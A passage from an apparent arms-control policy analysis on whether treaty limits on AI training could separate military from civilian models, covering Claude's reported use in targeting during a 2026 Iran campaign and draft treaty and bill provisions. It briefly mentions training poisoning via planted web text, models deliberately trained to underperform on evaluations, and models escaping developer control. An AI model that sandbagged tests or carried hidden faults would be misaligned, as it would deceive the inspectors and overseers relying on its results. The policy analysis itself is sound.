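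How a model is deployed affects how easily military and civilian versions can be told apart. Drones need models that navigate in real time on a small onboard computer, so these models are quite different from office assistants. Military planning and research have no such constraints, and a civilian model may serve them well. Hickey suggests measuring how much civilian progress improves military capability. If a 10 percent gain in civilian capability brings a 9 percent gain in military capability, the ratio is 0.9, and the two are very hard to separate. In 2024 he judged the ratio to be low, because models were too unreliable for many military settings and armed forces had barely adopted them.

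That judgment was soon out of date. But Hickey's analysis of general-purpose capabilities is still sound, and it supports his conclusion that limits on particular weapons platforms are more practical than limits on models. Limits on platforms would do little for a treaty on training. They would also miss a model that runs in a data centre and helps choose targets, because there is no distinctive hardware to inspect.

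### What is known about Claude in the Iran war

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, gives some idea of how much outsiders can learn about a model's actual use. It is well established that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, software built by the defence contractor Palantir, to identify high-priority targets and to help choose the weapons for attacking them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) attributes this account to senior US officials.

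Claude's part in Maven is less certain, though the reports agree. A *Washington Post* story carried by The News International cited three people familiar with Maven, and reported that Claude was embedded in the system as American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Next Web (2026) described Maven as using Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) in March that "It's our stack that runs the LLMs", meaning that large language models such as Claude run inside Palantir's software. His statement is consistent with the reports but does not show what Claude did.

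The most serious question concerns a strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war. According to Klare, the strike killed more than 170 people, most of them students, and US officials told *The New York Times* that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible.

Dario Amodei said in June that Anthropic did not have access to the system and did not know exactly how the military had used its models. In the same interview, quoted by The Next Web, he called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. He thought the military had followed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision, but without access he could hardly have confirmed this.

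An earlier statement suggests that the company's ignorance was not unusual. In February, before the war, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had not discussed with the Pentagon the use of Claude for specific operations. The statement concerned an earlier raid, so it is evidence of how the relationship worked but not of what happened with Minab.

It is not publicly known what, if anything, Claude contributed to the choice of that target. The version is also uncertain. Claude Gov is the most likely candidate because the Pentagon had used it since March 2025, but the press accounts refer only to "Claude".

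Under a test of actual use, a model that ranks targets for an air campaign is military by any sensible definition. This holds even if a human approves each strike, because the model still helps decide which strikes the human considers. Classification is therefore easy once the facts are known, and in this case they came out through officials and leaks during a closely watched war. If the same model had been used to order spare parts, people would have had little reason to leak that.

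Official announcements were a poor guide to whether the US military was using Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from government systems hours before the bombing began, but that the military kept using Claude. An inspector who relied on the ban would have wrongly concluded that the Pentagon had stopped using the model before the bombing.

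To do better, inspectors would need records of the requests to the model and its answers. The Pentagon or its contractors would hold those records, which would reveal which targets the military was considering and what it knew about them. A treaty could require the military to seal the records and open them years later. That might help establish responsibility for a strike, but by then it would be too late to classify the model.

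### Whether evaluations could show a military function

Inspectors who could not observe how a model is used might test it instead. The most informative test would probably compare a government variant with its commercial parent. Inspectors would give both models the same three sets of tasks: general problems, military work such as estimating a unit's strength from intercepted messages, and requests that the commercial version normally refuses. If the variant did no better on the general problems but much better on the intercepted messages, the company probably retrained it for intelligence work. A high score on a military test alone would be weaker evidence of retraining, because it could reflect the parent's general ability.

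This would be decent evidence of what the retraining was for, and it resembles export law's test for "peculiarly responsible" properties. It wouldn't show how the model was used. If an army had only rehosted the commercial model, the two sets of scores would match whether the army used it for payroll or for targeting. Specialised training also isn't always military. An insurance company might fine-tune a model to assess storm damage from satellite photographs, and this could make it better at assessing bomb damage.

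Commercial models also differ widely on military tasks, even without military training. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as national leaders and chose military actions. All three models attacked civilian objects in some simulations. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini's 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians late in a simulation than at the start, so the result depends partly on the test's length.

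These models are old by now, and their exact figures matter less than the size of the gap between them. If two public models can differ by a factor of four, a similar gap between an army's model and some other commercial model would prove very little. Inspectors would have to compare the army's model with its own parent, the commercial model it was built from.

Drinkall tested only public models and does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. It is unclear whether anyone has published a side-by-side test of a government variant and its commercial parent. One candidate for such a test is Defense Llama, which Drinkall lists among American military projects. Scale AI made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 for tasks such as analysing adversaries and suggesting courses of action. Anyone can download Llama 3, so a tester would need special access only to Defense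 Llama.

Hickey wants researchers to develop evaluations for military models and proposes that states share the less sensitive results. He also warns that testers may be unable to tell whether a developer trained a model on the test questions, and that a fixed set of scenarios can miss risks nobody anticipated. A ministry would also have reasons to manipulate a model's score. If military status brought an exemption, the ministry could train a mostly civilian model on a few thousand sample intelligence reports to raise the score. If the treaty restricted military models, it could train the model to do badly on purpose.

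### Do function tests track what states care about?

The strongest argument for classifying by function is that a model's function is what a rival government fears. A general staff has far more reason to care whether an enemy's model is choosing which of its airfields to bomb than whether that model shares a parent with a hospital's. Lineage and compute tests put the payroll model and the targeting model in the same class, which seems absurd if the treaty is about war. A function test also doesn't become outdated when companies find more efficient ways to train models.

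Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion. For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest that states try to manage behaviour rather than capabilities, because the effects of an action are easier to observe than the existence of a technology. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done. Even then, states might not know whether an AI model had contributed. The effects at Minab were visible to everyone, but more than three months later even Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part Claude had played, if any.

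The argument also depends on what the treaty is for. If states want to limit how armies use AI, they care about a model's function. But the treaty imagined here caps civilian training, presumably because its parties think very capable models are dangerous whoever owns them. The purpose of a training run matters little for that kind of danger, because a model that might escape its developer's control or help someone make a virus is no safer if a ministry bought it to answer questions about pay.

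Classifying a model by its use is seriously difficult even when everyone is honest, because the use can change from one prompt to the next. An analyst can ask a model to summarise a budget and then to assess a target. A version of the state-aircraft rule would require a treaty body to reclassify the model each time, which no such body could do. Secret deployment is a worse problem, because an army that hides its use of a model also hides the only evidence the test relies on.

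Function might still help narrow an exemption. A treaty could require a version to have a military user, a specific military purpose declared in advance, and data and compute consistent with that purpose. It could withdraw the exemption if any of these conditions turned out not to be met. A payroll version would then fail the purpose requirement, and the relief agency's borrowed model would lose its exemption when a civilian user took it over. A ministry could still lie about what it was training a model to do, but it would have to keep its contracts, data and chips consistent with the lie.

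## Could separate military models, or no exemption, avoid the problem?

Government versions are hard to classify because armies use models made from civilian ones and a treaty would probably exempt military systems. States could change either condition. Armies could use only models built for them from the start, so that no military model shared a base model with a public one. Or the treaty could limit military training as strictly as civilian training, so a company would gain nothing by calling a version military.

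### Why some researchers want separate military models

In their 2024 paper *Mind the Gap*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal conclude that governments may need to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models.

Khlaaf and her co-authors first object that policymakers had focused on whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological data. Almost no model exceeded the higher figure in 2024, so the rule did not cover the commercial models that armed forces were already adapting. Khlaaf and her co-authors were more worried about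 intelligence, surveillance and target selection, for which armies were already using AI. They cite Gospel and Lavender, Israeli systems that relied on personal information and, they argue, helped cause many civilian deaths in Gaza. Neither is a foundation model, but defence contractors were by then offering foundation models for similar work.

Personal data is central to one argument for separate military models. Companies train commercial models partly on personal details scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. An army can use the same details to identify and follow people, and so can its enemies. Attackers can sometimes recover training data by studying a model's answers, so keeping the weights secret does not fully protect the data. Methods for making a model "unlearn" particular data have not solved this, and one study found that they can let attackers reconstruct what the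 model was meant to forget.

*Mind the Gap* also argues that armies cannot trace where a commercial model came from. Military engineers normally document every component of a critical system. A commercial model learns from the open web, where an adversary could plant text that gives it a hidden fault, and from the ratings of workers the army has never vetted. The paper quotes the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases". The Pentagon has since used Claude in a war despite her warning.

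The argument about tracing supports separation better than the one about personal data. A ministry that controlled its own training could vet the data and the workers. But if it trained on the same web text as everyone else, its model would contain the same personal details. The paper concedes that military-only models would still make mistakes and could still leak data through their answers. It also calls on governments to find out whether anyone can build such a model without commercial sources.

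In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues recommend separation for nearly the opposite reason, which is to protect civilian research from the military. The group, based at Harvard and the US Army War College, fears that defence money will restrict what university laboratories can publish and draw researchers into military projects they did not clearly choose. They want universities and companies to commit publicly to separating their civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and funding.

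Simmons-Edler and colleagues would have each institution write its own commitment because they think no single policy would suit all of them. That makes the proposal much weaker than a treaty rule. They acknowledge that such commitments used to be common and that many institutions have quietly moved away from them.

Hosting civilian and military services in the same data centre also raises a problem in the laws of war. Under Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object that contributes effectively to military action can become a lawful target. A data centre that runs one model for both a hospital and an army's targeting staff might qualify. Using separate data centres would reduce the danger to the hospital even if both ran the same model, so this is a reason to separate hosting, but not necessarily training.

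### What a separate model would cost

Training a model from scratch takes far more compute than adapting one. The base model in the earlier comparison took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. To train its own equivalent, a ministry would need 10,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed for nearly four months. The chips alone would cost roughly $310 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen. In the same comparison, fine-tuning on intelligence reports took sixteen chips about nine days.

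The Pentagon could afford this, but many defence ministries would struggle, especially if they had to repeat the expense every year or two to keep up. The estimate also leaves out the cost of data, failed experiments and salaries.

A ministry that wants a separate military model may find it harder to get researchers than money. The commentary to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. It cites David Luan, who ran an Amazon research laboratory and said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. The ministry would have to hire researchers away from these companies or pay a company to do the work. If it paid a company, the same engineers might work on both the commercial and military models and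 carry methods from one to the other. Separating the staff would prevent that, but it would also move more researchers into full-time military work, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to avoid.

A ministry's first model would probably be worse than the commercial ones at general work. *Mind the Gap* partly answers this concern by arguing that narrow models built for one military purpose can do that job better than a general model. This is convincing for recognising vehicles in photographs, but less so for an analyst who wants one model to read four languages, write code and summarise a long report. The paper also asserts that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is hard to reconcile with more recent results, such as Anthropic's models predicting virus assembly without explicit training for it.

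In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions on a commercial model, which suggests that it would rather use commercial models than separate military ones. A defence contract also brings a company extra revenue from a base model it has already paid to train. But the dispute gave the Pentagon a motive to build its own model, because it would then not have to negotiate with a supplier over built-in restrictions.

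A ministry could compromise by training its own models for intelligence and targeting while buying commercial ones for payroll. That would be cheaper than training all its own models, but someone in the ministry would still have to apply the function test to decide which tasks required the military model. A logistics office that plans fuel deliveries for an air campaign, for example, could be classified either way.

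### How separation could widen the exemption

If a treaty required separate military models, inspectors would still need a lineage test to confirm that a military model had no civilian parent. They would also have the same trouble detecting distillation from a commercial model.

Separation creates a more serious problem when it succeeds. Suppose the treaty caps civilian training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and exempts models that are exclusively military. If the ministry adapts a commercial model, the large pre-training run still counts towards the cap, and the exemption covers, at most, the further training. But if the ministry trains its own model from scratch, none of the training counts, and it could lawfully use 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, ten times the civilian cap, without telling anyone.

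The capability gap would then probably reverse, and the most capable model in the world would be a military one in a classified facility, where few outsiders could notice if something went wrong. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that rapid militarisation of foundation models encourages premature deployment, especially in closed or classified settings. If states adopted the treaty because they feared losing control of very capable models, separate military models would increase that danger, even though they would be easier to classify under the treaty.

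Developing military models separately from commercial ones makes sense only if the military models have their own limit. States could set that limit in a second agreement, but if both agreements set the same limit on training, a single agreement would be simpler.

### One limit for civilian and military training

The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and co-authors takes this approach. Under Article IV, each government promises not to exceed the training limits itself and not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed them. The first promise covers a defence ministry, and the second covers its contractors.

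The article's exceptions depend on the activity. The treaty's technical body may authorise larger runs, or presume approval for medium-sized ones, when they are for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology or anything else its director-general considers safe. An army hospital could use the medical exception on the same terms as a civilian one.

This brings back a small function test. A driverless army supply truck is presumably a self-driving vehicle, but a rival might suspect that its software could also steer a tank. The wording also does not stop the director-general from declaring some defence activity safe, although the United States and China could each veto the decision.

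None of the draft's fifteen articles exempts armed forces or state laboratories. The table shows how the other main obligations would affect them.

| Article | Rule | Effect on armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| I | No party may develop or deploy superintelligence | Binds governments directly |
| V | Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in declared facilities | Includes military clusters |
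| VI | The technical body coordinates the tracking of new AI chips from the factory onwards | Leaves no separate military supply |
| VII | Inspectors or devices continuously check how the chips are used | Allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites |
| VIII and IX | Parties restrict research into more powerful or efficient AI, and check compliance | Includes military laboratories |
| X | Parties may request inspections of suspected sites | Includes military sites, but the United States and China must both agree to each inspection |
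| XIII | The technical body may test newly trained models | Includes military models |
| XV | A party may withdraw after 12 months' notice | A departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters |

The remaining articles, on definitions, institutions, disputes, enforcement and amendments, contain no military exemption either. Article XII mentions military action, but as a last resort against someone else's attempt to build superintelligence.

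Under Article X, a challenge inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own military bases. Routine monitoring of declared sites does not need such a vote, so this weakness mainly affects sites that a government has hidden.

A universal rule removes most of the classification problem for training. If a company wants to retrain an older commercial model, inspectors need to know how much compute the run will use and which methods the company will apply, but not whether the customer is a hospital or an army. Calling the base model military would no longer exempt its pre-training run, and a ministry would gain nothing by running the last stage of training itself. The draft's distinction between pre-training and post-training would still need care, but it doesn't depend on the customer.

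Scher and co-authors have a further reason to include governments, since a military exemption would give covert state-backed projects a legal way to operate. They name such projects as one of the two main threats to the agreement, along with countries that stay outside it.

### Why deployment is different

The draft agreement bans deploying superintelligence but places few other limits on the use of existing models. An army could keep using a commercial model to rank targets. Inspectors would not have to classify the army's copy, because few of the agreement's rules would depend on its classification.

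Many treaties would need to do more than limit compute, for instance by requiring safeguards on models that could help someone make a virus. A compute limit can be the same for a hospital and an army because a large training run carries similar risks whoever pays for it. A safeguard rule would be hard to apply equally to everyone, because some government laboratories legitimately need models that refuse less. The treaty would have to distinguish between users or purposes, so it would again need to classify government versions.

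The proposal leaves use largely unregulated because it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. One suggested method is to connect chips with slow network cables. With the methods of 2025, such chips could answer questions but not efficiently take part in large-scale training. An army could then keep its prompts secret. Reinforcement learning makes slow cables a less reliable safeguard, because the model spends part of training generating answers.

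The authors also think this approach requires governments to control use as well as training if an existing model could cause a catastrophe through its use or do much of the work of developing new AI. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not obviously do either. Models have become far more capable since, so negotiators today could not simply adopt that judgement.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

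A bill in the US Congress, unveiled by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, also uses universal language. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases and was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

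In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent systems. That phrase contains no exception for defence work, and it clearly covers a company that trains a model for the Pentagon. It may not cover the Pentagon's own developers, because American courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, though "entity" may be broad enough to include it. A treaty should avoid this doubt by naming governments, as Scher and co-authors do.

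The bill's approval process seems designed mainly for companies. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says firms would submit plans to the new department before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Delivering a model to a classified network may not count as public deployment, so a defence version might not need final approval even though a company made it.

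Two other provisions would affect government versions more than their sponsors have discussed. One, in the bill, bans systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A national nuclear weapons laboratory might want a model that can help design nuclear weapons. Without an exemption, no company could lawfully supply one.

The definition of superintelligence also includes a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the prohibited level. A base model could therefore be illegal even if nobody had modified it. This avoids some arguments about when a modified model counts as a new one, but people would argue instead about which modifications are easy.

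### Secrecy and sovereignty

Armed forces would object to a universal rule mainly because of inspections, which under the draft agreement would include supervised access to classified training data. If a ministry refused to give enough access, the technical body could block the run.

Other provisions expose more than the training data. A party must give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished one, and the body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China unfiltered. Article XIII bars parties from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees, so the weights are probably safe from rivals. But a report on a French military training run would go to both Washington and Beijing, and France would have no say.

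Scher and co-authors answer part of this objection. At sensitive facilities, the technical body could rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. In a challenge inspection, the inspected state would have to approve the inspectors, who could report only what was relevant to the agreement. They admit that the plan could still leak sensitive information, and that other states might see more lenient treatment of military sites as unfair.

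The concession to armies is also narrower than it looks, because the owner must switch off any set of chips whose use the technical body decides it cannot verify. A ministry that refused closer monitoring could therefore lose the use of its own data centre.

The precedent cited for constant monitoring is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. This shows that such monitoring is feasible, but it is weaker evidence that great powers would accept it at military sites, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the agency's inspections.

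Much of the secrecy objection is to inspection rather than to the training limit itself. A government could accept the same limit for its army as for its companies and negotiate separately over how other countries would verify compliance. Looser checks would make it easier to exceed the limit undetected, but doing so would still violate the treaty. Under an exemption, the same training run would be legal, and other countries would have no grounds under the treaty to object.

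Concerns about sovereignty are harder to accommodate. Roll Call reported that at the United Nations in September, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A government that sees AI this way will not want to limit its own army's use of it. The draft agreement gives the United States and China vetoes over the technical body's decisions, which should make the agreement more acceptable to them, but it guarantees no other country a seat on the Executive Council.

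Any party may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, as in many arms control treaties. But withdrawal gives a state much less freedom than it usually would, because the state must give up its large chip clusters and others could still attack its AI hardware if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

The authors accept these drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead in AI, because they think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify them. This is a reasonable answer only to a government that shares their estimate of the danger, and they acknowledged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

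They therefore sketch a gradual route. In its second stage, the two countries would exchange confidential reports each year on their high-consequence AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations but not its weights or algorithms. The outline does not exempt military systems from these reports. An army that reported the purpose of its most capable model would give its rival useful intelligence, so the dispute over a military exemption would probably begin at this stage, well before anyone agreed to limit training.
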